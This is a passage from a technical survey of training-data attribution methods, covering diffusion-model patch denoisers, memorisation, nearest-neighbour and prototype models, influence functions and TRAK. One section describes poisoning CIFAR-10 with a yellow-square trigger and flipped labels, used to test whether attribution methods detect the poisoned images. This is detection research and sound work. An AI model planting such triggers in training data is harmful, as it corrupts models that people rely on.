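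$$D(x)_\ell=\sum_u w_u\,u_0,\qquad w_u\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_\ell-u\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x_\ell$ is the square patch around the pixel, $u$ runs over all patches of that size in all training images, and $u_0$ is the patch's central pixel. This is again a Nadaraya-Watson average, but distant parts of the picture can now follow different training images. The shift property alone would produce only shifted copies, so the new combinations come from restricting each pixel to its surroundings.

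Their simplest case has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal denoiser can generate only these two images. The patch version can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. It can generate stripes two pixels wide, because each pixel matches six of the nine pixels in its patch, but not stripes one pixel wide. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

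Kamb and Ganguli then compared the formula with trained networks, starting both from the same noise. They tuned the patch size at each noise level to match the networks, and it shrank from large early in generation to less than about five pixels across near the end. For the best-predicted network on each of four simple image data sets, the formula explained a median of 94% to 96% of the variation in pixel values. It also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs, which arise because the details of each part of the picture are generated without information about distant parts.

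The fit was weaker for a network that also had attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. On 100 images from a model trained on CIFAR-10, the patch formula explained a median of 77%, compared with 48% for the ideal denoiser. The network often produced a coherent object where the formula gave only a rough mosaic. Many current image generators use attention, so the patch average describes them only partly at best.

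### Data, architecture or both

Researchers disagree about why patches describe the outputs well. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the cause is the data, not convolution. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and the best linear denoiser also relies on nearby pixels, although it has no built-in preference for them. On specialised data sets, the relevant regions had very different shapes. A patch formula based on these correlations matched a trained network better than earlier hand-designed formulas did.

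*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) uses a related method that estimates whole patches and averages them where they overlap. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, showed that all these methods are versions of one formula. Earlier versions treated all pixels in a patch as equally important and ignored the rest. Niedoba and colleagues let each pixel's importance vary smoothly and fitted it to a trained network's outputs. This reduced the error for all three methods they tested, most at intermediate noise levels, but a formula fitted to a network is better evidence of what the network computes than of why the network computes it.

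Levine and Weiss (2026) object in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither data statistics nor patch size is enough. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA face photographs and generated images from the same noise. Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, so adding more lets each output pixel depend on a larger region.

| Network | Generated images |
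|---|---|
| Standard, with 3 pooling layers | New and fairly realistic faces |
| 4 pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| 2 pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Edges wrap around | Faces that ignore position in the frame |

The data statistics were identical in every row, so they can't explain the differences. Patch size could explain the pooling results, but reducing the number of channels blurred the faces without changing the region each pixel can depend on. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model works well only if its architecture suits the images it has to generate.

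### When copying begins

Many networks could learn to copy their training images if trained for long enough. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long this takes. They trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale faces from CelebA. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

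The network began generating good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. It began copying training images after about 300 steps per image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 2.5 million for 8,192. With 32,768 images, its loss on new images was still close to its training loss after 11 million steps. Larger data sets therefore give developers more time to stop training while the images are good but aren't copies. Wider networks reached both stages sooner.

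Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later for larger training sets even when the network trains on every image in every step. Training on each image more often therefore does not by itself explain why copying starts earlier with small sets. Their explanation is that networks first learn the smooth part of the ideal denoiser, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces, and later learn the sharp details specific to the training set.

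*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) also found that the delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of images. By the end of its training runs, between 1% and 100% of generated images were copies, and the largest training set had the lowest rate. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) derives the same proportionality for kernel regression.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed it for 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Among networks with 3 million to 201 million parameters, larger ones started copying sooner but produced better images before they did, so a simple trade-off between network size and data doesn't describe the results. The effect of batch size is less clear. Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch roughly halved the number of steps before copying, whereas *The Physics of Data and Tasks* reports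 almost no effect.

Marion and Wu consider it mostly settled why large diffusion models don't copy their training images, because developers stop training long before copying would begin. They think it is much less clear what the models learn before then. Standard measures of image quality don't separate this earlier phase from copying. In Marion and Wu's experiments, the scores were almost the same whether they compared generated images with the training set or with new images.

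*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that diffusion models reproduced common examples earlier than rare ones. It used artificial data with known rules, so the probability of each example was known. If the result carries over to photographs, an unusual picture may be safer from copying than a typical one.

### What patches would let one trace

If a generator computed the patch average exactly, each pixel at each step would have a list of training patches with weights that sum to one. A person could then trace the collar of a generated shirt to one photograph and the sleeve to another. Kamb and Ganguli prove that each pixel of such a generator's finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings.

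The usual deletion formula applies to the list for one step, but only while the noisy image stays fixed. Removing a patch changes the image passed to the next step, and so may change which patches match later. To measure the full effect of deleting a training image, one would have to remove it and run the generator again from the same noise, which the patch formula allows without retraining.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, use patch weights to trace images generated by ordinary networks back to training images. They add noise to a finished image, compare its patches with those of every training image, and add up the weights of the 100 best matches in each training image. Because they leave out the other patches, the scores no longer account for the whole output. The method never uses the network, so it gives the same answer for any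 two models that produce the same image.

They tested whether the scores predicted how a model's loss on a generated image would change when the model was trained on random halves of the data. The rank correlation was 0.16 for a subset of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 0.07 for the full data set. Both figures were well above those for CLIP, a network that compares images by content (0.04 and 0.02), and somewhat below those for the best method that used the model's gradients (0.19 and 0.11). The patch weights therefore contain a little information about the effect of removing data.

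Even perfect patch weights could mislead readers about which images were needed. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces generated similar images from the same noise until they began copying their training data. A patch average would credit entirely different photographs for each model, although replacing the whole training set had changed the generated images little.

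Levine and Weiss give the extreme case of a linear denoiser, whose generated images depend on the training set only through its mean (the average image) and covariance (how pixels vary together). They trained one linear denoiser on CelebA and a second only on images generated by the first. From the same noise, the two produced very similar images.

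## Networks built to predict by averaging training labels

The patch formula only approximates what an image generator computes, but a developer can also design a network whose output is a Nadaraya-Watson average. In the usual version, a neural network called the encoder turns each input $x$ into a list of features, $g(x)$. The model then averages the labels of stored training examples, weighting each label $y_i$ in proportion to the similarity $K(g(x),g(x_i))$ between the query $x$ and example $x_i$. In classification, each label is a list with 1 for the example's class and 0 for every other class, so the output is a list of class probabilities.

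The kernel is fixed if the encoder stays fixed after training, so the earlier formulas give exact contributions, label sensitivities and deletion effects. These are exact only for that encoder, which was usually trained on the same examples.

### Replacing the output layer

The last layer of an ordinary classifier multiplies the features by a matrix of learned parameters to get a score for each class. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) replaces this layer with the average above, using the kernel $\exp(-\|g(x)-g(x_i)\|^2)$. The kernel has no bandwidth to tune, because the encoder $g$ can learn to spread the features out or pull them together.

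Comparing every example with the whole training set at each training step would take too long, so the model predicts each label from the other examples in the same random batch. It leaves out the example itself because that example's label is the one being predicted. Cross-validation chooses a bandwidth in the same way, but here training sets every parameter of the encoder, so the labels influence the kernel far more.

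Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, used the same design for images, with the kernel $\exp(-\|g(x)-g(x_i)\|)$ and a random set of labelled images drawn at each training step. The table gives the accuracy of both systems and of the same networks with an ordinary output layer.

| System | Data set | Ordinary layer | Average of labels |
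|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 89.7% |
| Card and colleagues | Amazon reviews, 1 to 5 stars | 74.0% | 73.8% |
| Card and colleagues | Forest cover types | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| Wang and Sabuncu | CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| Wang and Sabuncu | Dog breeds | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| Wang and Sabuncu | Bird species | 50.2% | 53.0% |
| Wang and Sabuncu | Aircraft models | 50.6% | 60.1% |

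Forest cover gave the worst result of the nine data sets Card and colleagues tried. On the other eight, which included tables, images and text, the two versions were within 0.3 points of each other. The large gains for birds and aircraft come from small data sets with subtle differences between classes, where Wang and Sabuncu expect averaging to do best. So on these tasks, making the last step traceable reduced accuracy little or not at all.

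Predicting by averaging training labels takes more computation than using an ordinary output layer. For Card and colleagues, each pass through the data during training took about 50% longer. At prediction time, the training examples' features are already stored, so the model only has to encode the query and measure its distances to them. On the bird images, Wang and Sabuncu's model took 7.8 milliseconds per query, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary layer.

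Grouping each class's features into clusters and storing only the cluster centres removes nearly all of the extra time. But each centre averages many images' features, so the weights no longer correspond to single images. Storing the real image closest to each centre instead makes the list of weights readable again and lowers accuracy slightly, but it leaves the other training images out of the list.

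Wang and Sabuncu use the deletion formula to find stored images that help or harm a prediction. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and a stored image has a weight of 0.2. If that image belongs to the correct class, removing it lowers the probability to $(0.6-0.2)/0.8=0.5$. If it belongs to another class, removing it raises the probability to $0.6/0.8=0.75$. In one case, the network misclassified a Barberton daisy as a sunflower. The most harmful images were those it scored as most similar to the query, and the most helpful were daisies of other colours, which suggests that the network relied too much on colour and shape. This diagnosis requires knowing the query's correct class.

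### Long lists and distant neighbours

A trace of this kind can be exact without singling out any examples. The training loss falls as the total weight on the correct class rises, however that weight is divided among the class's examples. In the extreme case, an encoder maps all 6,000 images of a class to the same point. Each image then has a weight of 1/6,000, and the weights identify only the class. Card and colleagues show a milder case with pictures of clothing, where the four nearest training images share the query's label and have about equal weights.

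A few neighbours can summarise a prediction well. The single nearest example gave the same answer as the full average for 96% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of forest plots, and the nearest ten did so for 98% and 77%. But a short list is not a complete account of the prediction, because it usually took a substantial share of the training set to guarantee the predicted label whatever the remaining labels were.

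Dividing by the total similarity also hides how far away the examples are, since the weights sum to one even when no stored example resembles the query. Card and colleagues therefore keep the undivided total for each class and compare it with the totals for held-out examples, which gives a credibility score between 0 and 1. When they trained a model on six of the seven forest types and tested it on the seventh, credibility averaged only 0.2, while a similar score based on an ordinary classifier's probabilities averaged 0.9.

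### Language models with a store of contexts

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added an average of this kind to a language model they had already trained. They ran the model over a text and, at each position, stored its internal representation of the preceding words and the word that came next. To predict a new word, their system finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one and weights them with a Gaussian kernel. The probability of a word is the total weight of the contexts it followed.

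The system then mixes this result with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{store}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x).$$

The best $\lambda$ for Wikipedia text was 0.25, so only a quarter of the total probability came from the store. A stored context with a weight of 0.4 therefore adds 0.1 to the probability of its next word. The other three quarters come from an ordinary network with no such list, so completeness fails. Deleting a context is also slightly more complicated, because the next-closest context replaces it, as in the earlier two-neighbour example. With 1,024 neighbours, the replacement usually has little weight.

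The store improved predictions even though it contained only text the model had already trained on. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, fell from 18.65 to 16.12. The gains were largest for rare patterns such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* later applied the method to translation and described it as interpretable because users can inspect the examples behind each prediction.

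The improvement doesn't all come from remembering individual examples. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, replaced a store of nearly 150 million contexts with a second output layer that had one learned vector per word. This layer used the same internal representation as the store and kept about 55% of the gain without any stored examples. Lower perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the listed contexts were needed.

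A store also takes a lot of memory, about 300 gigabytes in that experiment. According to *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025), developers commonly compress the stored vectors. Compression changes the distances and therefore the weights. Khandelwal and colleagues got a perplexity of 16.5 with compressed vectors and 16.06 when they calculated the weights from the full ones.

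Averaging next words is less useful when an answer depends on several passages. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added stores of up to 610 million tokens to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Perplexity fell when the store matched the test text, but scores on most reasoning tasks stayed the same or fell. One question asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and guest-starred in *Twin Peaks*. The store returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* because no single context combined the two facts. Even when Geng and colleagues ensured that the correct answer was among the neighbours, the system scored only about 50 out of 100 on such questions. The trace remains exact in these cases, but it lists passages relevant to only part of the question.

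### Naming an example without averaging

*Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) trains a network to identify a training example directly. The output layer has one unit for each example. For training image number 17, the correct output is 17 or, with a probability that the developer chooses, the number of another image from the same class. For a new image, the network predicts the class of the training example with the highest score.

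A network that always had to identify the exact image classified only 30.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When half of the targets were other images of the same class, accuracy rose to 65.1%. A two-branch version reached 83.2% because one branch predicts the class in the ordinary way and the other identifies a training example.

In the two-branch version, the named example isn't a term in the prediction, so deleting its output unit would leave the class probabilities unchanged. The branches can also indicate different classes. In a test with 30% of the MNIST digits, the class branch was right for 98.9% of test images, but the index branch's top-ranked example came from the correct class only 79.7% of the time. The index branch is better understood as a learned search for similar images than as a breakdown of the prediction.

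The output layer also grows with the training set. For 60,000 MNIST images, it accounted for 123 million of the single-branch network's 129 million parameters. Kayyam and colleagues suggest indexing only selected examples, but the network could then never identify the others.

### PRISM: prototypes instead of stored examples

PRISM is a language model that replaces the store with a much smaller set of learned vectors, called prototypes. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The largest used 16,384 prototypes, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues stored 103 million contexts for their main experiment.

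At each position in a text, an ordinary transformer computes a final vector $z$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$. This gives one score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the model turns the logits into probabilities. PRISM first measures the cosine similarity between $z$ and each prototype $p_i$. It sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest few, such as 32. With these activations $a_i$, it splits the vector and the logits into

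$$z=\sum_i a_i\,p_i+r,\qquad Wz=\sum_i a_i\,(Wp_i)+Wr,$$

where the residual $r$ is whatever the active prototypes leave unexplained.

Each $Wp_i$ is a fixed list of token scores, so one can see which tokens a prototype supports. Ley and colleagues give the example "it can be fixed with a little", from a model trained on simple children's stories. One prototype, associated with common phrases, supports "bit". Another, associated with practical actions, supports "help", and a third supports "love" and "care".

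The split is exact by definition and would be just as exact with random prototypes, because the residual makes up any difference. What makes the prototypes informative is the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_0\,\overline{\|r\|^2}-\frac{\lambda_1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_t a_{t,i}-\frac{\lambda_2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i a_{t,i}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of prototypes, $T$ is the number of text positions in the batch, and the bar denotes an average over positions. The first term is the usual cross-entropy for predicting the next token, and the second keeps the residual small. The last two are clustering terms, which pull each prototype towards its closest text position and each position towards its closest prototype.

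In a 124-million-parameter model trained on the children's stories, clustering raised the prototypes' average similarity to their closest text positions from 0.18 to 0.99, while cross-entropy rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. Removing the prototypes from the trained model then added 8.08 to the cross-entropy, while removing the residual added 0.64. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the prototypes, but the residual is more than a small correction, since removing it raises perplexity from about 3.5 to 6.6.

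PRISM isn't a Nadaraya-Watson estimator. Its activations are non-negative but needn't sum to one, and a prototype can lower a token's score as well as raise it. More importantly for tracing, the prototypes are learned cluster centres rather than stored examples. They start as random vectors, and no step replaces them with real text positions. To connect a prototype to training text, Ley and colleagues look up the contexts that activate it most. This search finds text that resembles the finished prototype, but different text may have shaped it during training.

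The next table compares PRISM with dense models, meaning ordinary transformers of the same size, when both are trained on 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks.

| Training text | Parameters | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23% | 42.91% | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20% | 44.88% | 17.83 | 20.22 |
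| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35% | 45.22% | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89% | 48.95% | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| Nemotron | 1.6 billion | 49.67% | 47.32% | 15.50 | 17.90 |

PRISM's accuracy is within 2.5 points of the dense model's in every row, but its perplexity is always higher. On Nemotron, Ley and colleagues continued training PRISM to 50 billion tokens, and it reached 49.75%, which only matches the dense model's accuracy at 10 billion tokens. They didn't train a dense model for longer. In the largest model, the prototypes add only 1.7% to the parameters, and training runs at 97% of the dense model's speed.

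### Faster influence scores

To rank training examples for a prediction, Ley and colleagues use influence functions but treat only the prototypes as adjustable. The score of a training position is

$$\nabla_P L_{\text{query}}\cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla_P L_{\text{train}},$$

where $P$ stands for all the prototypes and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to them. Holding the activations fixed, a training position has a non-zero gradient only for its own active prototypes, so a short record per position is enough. Clustering also makes $H$ easier to approximate, because it reduces the overlap between groups of prototypes that are active together.

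With these records saved in advance, scoring was 470 times faster than with EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for influence functions in large language models. Without saved records, it was only about twice as fast. The test used the 124-million-parameter children's-story model and five query contexts.

The fast scores recovered roughly 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in the top 5%. They also overlapped substantially with the EK-FAC ranking, which Ley and colleagues treat as a reference rather than the truth. The speed-up is therefore better established than how accurately the scores estimate the effects of deleting training sequences.

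### Deleting from the store and retraining the encoder

Removing an example from a store takes no retraining, but the encoder still reflects what it learned from that example. Let $S$ be the full store and $S'$ the store without the example, and let $g'$ be the encoder after retraining without it. The full deletion effect has two parts:

$$f_{g,S}(x)-f_{g',S'}(x)=\bigl[f_{g,S}(x)-f_{g,S'}(x)\bigr]+\bigl[f_{g,S'}(x)-f_{g',S'}(x)\bigr].$$

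The deletion formula gives the first bracket exactly. Computing the second bracket requires retraining the network. The second bracket plays the same role for deletion as the reweighting term does for label sensitivity.

The second part can account for the whole effect. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, deleting the mislabelled point S corrects the answer only if the rule then chooses its coordinate again. Someone who tests only deletions from the store would therefore wrongly conclude that S did not cause the error.

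PRISM has the same limitation. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that retraining could also change the internal representations that determine which prototypes become active, and they leave this question to future work. They do show that suppressing prototypes can control behaviour. Suppressing 86 prototypes linked to sexual content lowered the average rating for such content from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with almost no change in text quality. But this isn't equivalent to deleting the training data behind those prototypes, because the intervention subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, which reversed the contributions instead of just removing them, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

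No published experiment on these designs seems to compare removing an example from the store with retraining the encoder without it. Khandelwal and colleagues tested two models on novels, with and without the same store of book text, and their results are indirect evidence that the encoder matters.

| Model's training text | Perplexity without a store | Perplexity with the book store |
|---|---|---|
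| Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia | 34.84 | 20.47 |

With the same stored examples, the model trained on Wikipedia had almost twice the perplexity. Some of the difference comes from the model's own prediction, which the system mixes with the prediction from the stored examples. The comparison also replaces the entire training set, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a single example.

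The second bracket is zero if the encoder never trained on the stored example. In another experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a store built from nearly 3 billion, so the encoder had never trained on more than 96% of the stored contexts. Removing any of those contexts from the store gives the full deletion effect, as long as $\lambda$ and the other settings stay fixed. The system reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion tokens, so keeping most of the data out of training didn't make predictions worse here.

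Geng and colleagues describe SILO, a system that uses this separation for legal reasons. Its developers train the language model only on permissively licensed text and keep other text in a store. If a copyright holder objects, the developers can delete the text from the store, and no trace of it remains in the model's parameters. The permissively licensed text still affects every weight, and the store can't be used to trace that influence.

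## Tests against retraining

Removing an example from an ordinary network's training set means retraining the network, unlike deleting a document from SILO's store. Attribution methods are meant to avoid this retraining, so researchers check them on a sample of cases by changing the training data, retraining, and comparing the new outputs with those predicted from the attribution scores.

### Leave-one-out tests and the linear datamodeling score

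A leave-one-out test removes one example or group, retrains the model, and measures the deletion effect directly. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* applies this test to a linear classifier that uses a network's fixed features to distinguish male from female gorillas. Maturing males, whose sex is hard to see, were over-represented among the training images that contributed most. But removing all the images of any one gorilla and refitting the classifier hardly changed how well it separated the sexes in new gorillas. So even in a linear model, a large contribution doesn't imply that the example was needed.

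In a large training set, one example often has too little effect to stand out from the random differences between training runs, so most tests now remove many examples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the usual measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. Let $f(S_j)$ be the output of model $j$ for some query. If an attribution method gives example $i$ the score $\tau_i$, its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores in it:

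$$g(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i,\qquad \mathrm{LDS}=\rho\bigl(\{f(S_j)\},\{g(S_j)\}\bigr).$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rank the subsets correctly and about 0 if they are no better than chance. The tester averages it over many queries. Since $\rho$ depends only on the order, a method can score perfectly with predictions that are far too large or too small.

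The Nadaraya-Watson example with A, B and C shows how the score works. The table lists the output at the query 2 with one example removed, next to the sums of two kinds of score.

| Training subset | Actual output | Sum of contributions | Sum of deletion effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.64 | 0.90 | −2.54 |
| B, C | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| A, C | 6.54 | 3.60 | 2.36 |

The deletion effects rank the subsets correctly and get an LDS of 1. The contributions add up exactly to the original output, but they swap the last two subsets and get 0.5. If the tester removes two examples instead of one, training on A, B or C alone gives outputs of 0, 2 and 8, and the contributions score 1 while the deletion effects score 0.5. An LDS therefore means little unless the reader knows how much data the tester removed, which ranges from 1% to half of the training set in published tests.

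Another approach fits the scores directly to retrained models. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on many random subsets of the training data and used linear regression to predict the output from which examples were present. These regressions, which they call datamodels, predict accurately and assume nothing about the network's kernel. Park and colleagues treat them as a benchmark for methods that need less computation, noting that datamodels may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs.

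### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate deletion effects from the final parameters alone. Suppose training has minimised the average loss over $n$ examples, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of that average, which describes its curvature. Removing example $i$ moves the minimum by roughly $H^{-1}\nabla L_i/n$, where $L_i$ is the example's loss. The deletion effect at a query $x$ is therefore approximately

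$$f(x)-f_{-i}(x)\approx-\frac1n\nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_i=\frac{r_i}{n}\,\nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla f(x_i),$$

where $r_i$ is again minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at $x_i$. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, point out that the second form is the example's error times a kernel. This kernel is the tangent kernel at the end of training, rescaled by the curvature. The formula assumes that the gradients and the curvature stay fixed when the example goes.

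In linear regression, the estimated effect of including an example is its weight in the prediction times its remaining error. The exact effect is this product divided by one minus the example's weight in its own prediction. In the earlier model that always outputs $\theta$ and has targets 1 and 3, each target has a weight of 0.5. The estimated effect of including the 1 is $0.5\times(1-2)=-0.5$, and dividing by $1-0.5$ gives the true effect, −1. In a large data set this correction is usually small.

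Training a deep network rarely ends at a unique minimum, and $H$ may have no inverse, so researchers replace $H$ with a simpler matrix that is always invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* notes that several earlier studies had found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that these estimates answer a different question. They describe what happens if someone starts from the trained network, with parameters $\theta_s$, and changes one example's weight while holding the network close to its current predictions and parameters. For squared error, removing example $j$ then means minimising

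$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tfrac12\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\theta_s}(x_i)\bigr)^2+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2-\frac1nL_j(\theta).$$

*Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that, for this problem, influence functions with the simpler matrix give the exact rate of change as the example's weight starts to change. The error comes from using that rate to predict the result of retraining from scratch.

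The two-target model shows the difference. Suppose training starts from $\theta=0$ and stops early, when $\theta=1$. The target 1 then has no error, so influence functions give it no effect. But training for the same time without that target ends at $\theta=0.88$, because the target had helped pull $\theta$ upwards earlier in the run.

### Surrogates that copy a trained network

Another group of methods replaces the network with a model that is easier to trace. The representer-point method, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps every layer fixed except the last. It retrains the last layer to reproduce the network's outputs, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on its parameters. By the representer theorem, the new output is

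$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,\varphi(x_i)\cdot\varphi(x),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \hat f(x_i)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the representation that enters the last layer.

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion*, found two faults in this method on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Changing the strength of the penalty changed the top three training images for the same test image, so it was unclear whether the list explained the original network or the retrained one. At a given strength, four different test images from one predicted class got the same three training images in the same order, because the coefficients $\alpha_i$ varied so much that they determined the ranking almost regardless of the test image. They proposed a version that also uses second derivatives, which gave each test image its own list and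 was up to 3% better at finding wrong labels.

A surrogate can use the tangent kernel instead, which includes the gradients of all layers. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) computed this kernel at the end of training and fitted a linear classifier to it, using the original training labels. They ranked test inputs by the probability that each model assigned to the correct class, then compared the classifier's ranking with the network's. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.88 for eight combinations of network and data set, and the two models' accuracies differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. For ResNet18, an image classifier, computing the kernel took 389 hours, but compressing the gradients with random projections reduced this to just over one hour.

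These figures measure how well a surrogate copies the network on unchanged data, not whether it has found the examples that made the network behave as it does. To compare copying with finding those examples, Engel and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 by putting a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and changing those images' labels to one chosen class. The network learned to give that label to images with a square. On clean test images, a surrogate built on last-layer features matched the network almost as well as one built on a compressed tangent kernel, with rank correlations of 0.552 and 0.554.

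They then flagged a test image as poisoned if three of the five training images most similar to it were poisoned. With the tangent kernel, 99.99% of the flagged images contained the square, compared with only 1.65% with last-layer features. The last-layer surrogate had also failed to copy the network on images with a square, where its accuracy differed from the network's by 81 percentage points. Its agreement with the network on clean images had not revealed this failure.

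Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024), in *DualXDA*, report a similar mismatch between two surrogates for a classifier of animal photographs. Their method replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that depends on only some of the training examples. The resulting surrogate resembled the original network about as closely as the one built from representer points. When they planted a visual shortcut in the training data, their method identified the responsible images perfectly, whereas representer points scored about 0.2 out of 1. On handwritten digits, their method failed the same test at all three of its main settings and got a perfect score only at a much lower setting.

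For each test input, Tsai and colleagues removed up to 10% of the training set, starting with the examples that the method being tested scored as lowering the network's output most. They then retrained the network and measured how much the output rose. The networks were small binary classifiers. One of the methods, TracIn, multiplies each example's error by its tangent kernel with the test input at several saved points in training and adds up the results, so it is a coarse version of the path-kernel contributions.

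| Method | Rise in output, MNIST | Rise in output, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 |
| Final tangent kernel, coefficients fitted to the network's outputs | 1.88 | 2.27 |
| Final tangent kernel, final errors | 2.41 | 2.81 |
| Final tangent kernel, errors added up over training | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 |

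The second, third and fourth rows use the same kernel and differ only in the coefficients. The coefficients fitted to copy the network's outputs did worst, and those that added up its errors over training did best. Tsai and colleagues suggest that an example's error gives little information once the network has fitted it. With errors added up over training, replacing the final tangent kernel with the one from before training cut the rise on CIFAR-10 from 3.26 to 1.35, so the network's learned features were important for finding these examples. The differences on MNIST are less certain, with margins of error between about 0.3 and 0.5.

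A surrogate that reproduces every output of a model can still be useless for predicting the effect of changing the training data. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, a surrogate that always uses the first coordinate gives the same answer as the real rule to every query. But changing the label of S makes the real rule switch coordinates while the surrogate keeps using the first, and no one could predict that switch from the outputs on the original data alone.

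### TRAK

TRAK also keeps the learned features fixed, but Park and colleagues designed it to predict the effect of removing data. It first approximates the trained classifier as linear in its parameters:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta^*}(x)+\nabla f_{\theta^*}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*).$$

This turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and statisticians have long had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. Applied directly, the formula would need a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, as *DsDm* (2024) explains, so TRAK compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector $\phi$ by random projection. In simplified form, the score of example $i$ is

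$$\tau_i=\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's correct label. TRAK averages these scores over several trained networks, because networks trained on the same data differ.

Park and colleagues found TRAK about as accurate as datamodels, with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation, on CIFAR-10 and on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. Earlier versions of influence functions did much worse on the same tests. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examined TRAK's approximations one at a time on a classifier with several classes. Treating the model as linear largely preserved the ranking of the examples by true influence, and the leave-one-out formula wasn't the main source of ranking errors either.

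### Differentiating through the whole run

An example can change the direction of training early on, and then every later gradient changes as well. To include this, one can treat the whole training run as a function of the data. Give each example's loss a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 in the original run and 0 if the example is absent, and let $F(w)$ be the output after training with these weights. For small changes,

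$$F(w)\approx F(1,\dots,1)+\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i-1).$$

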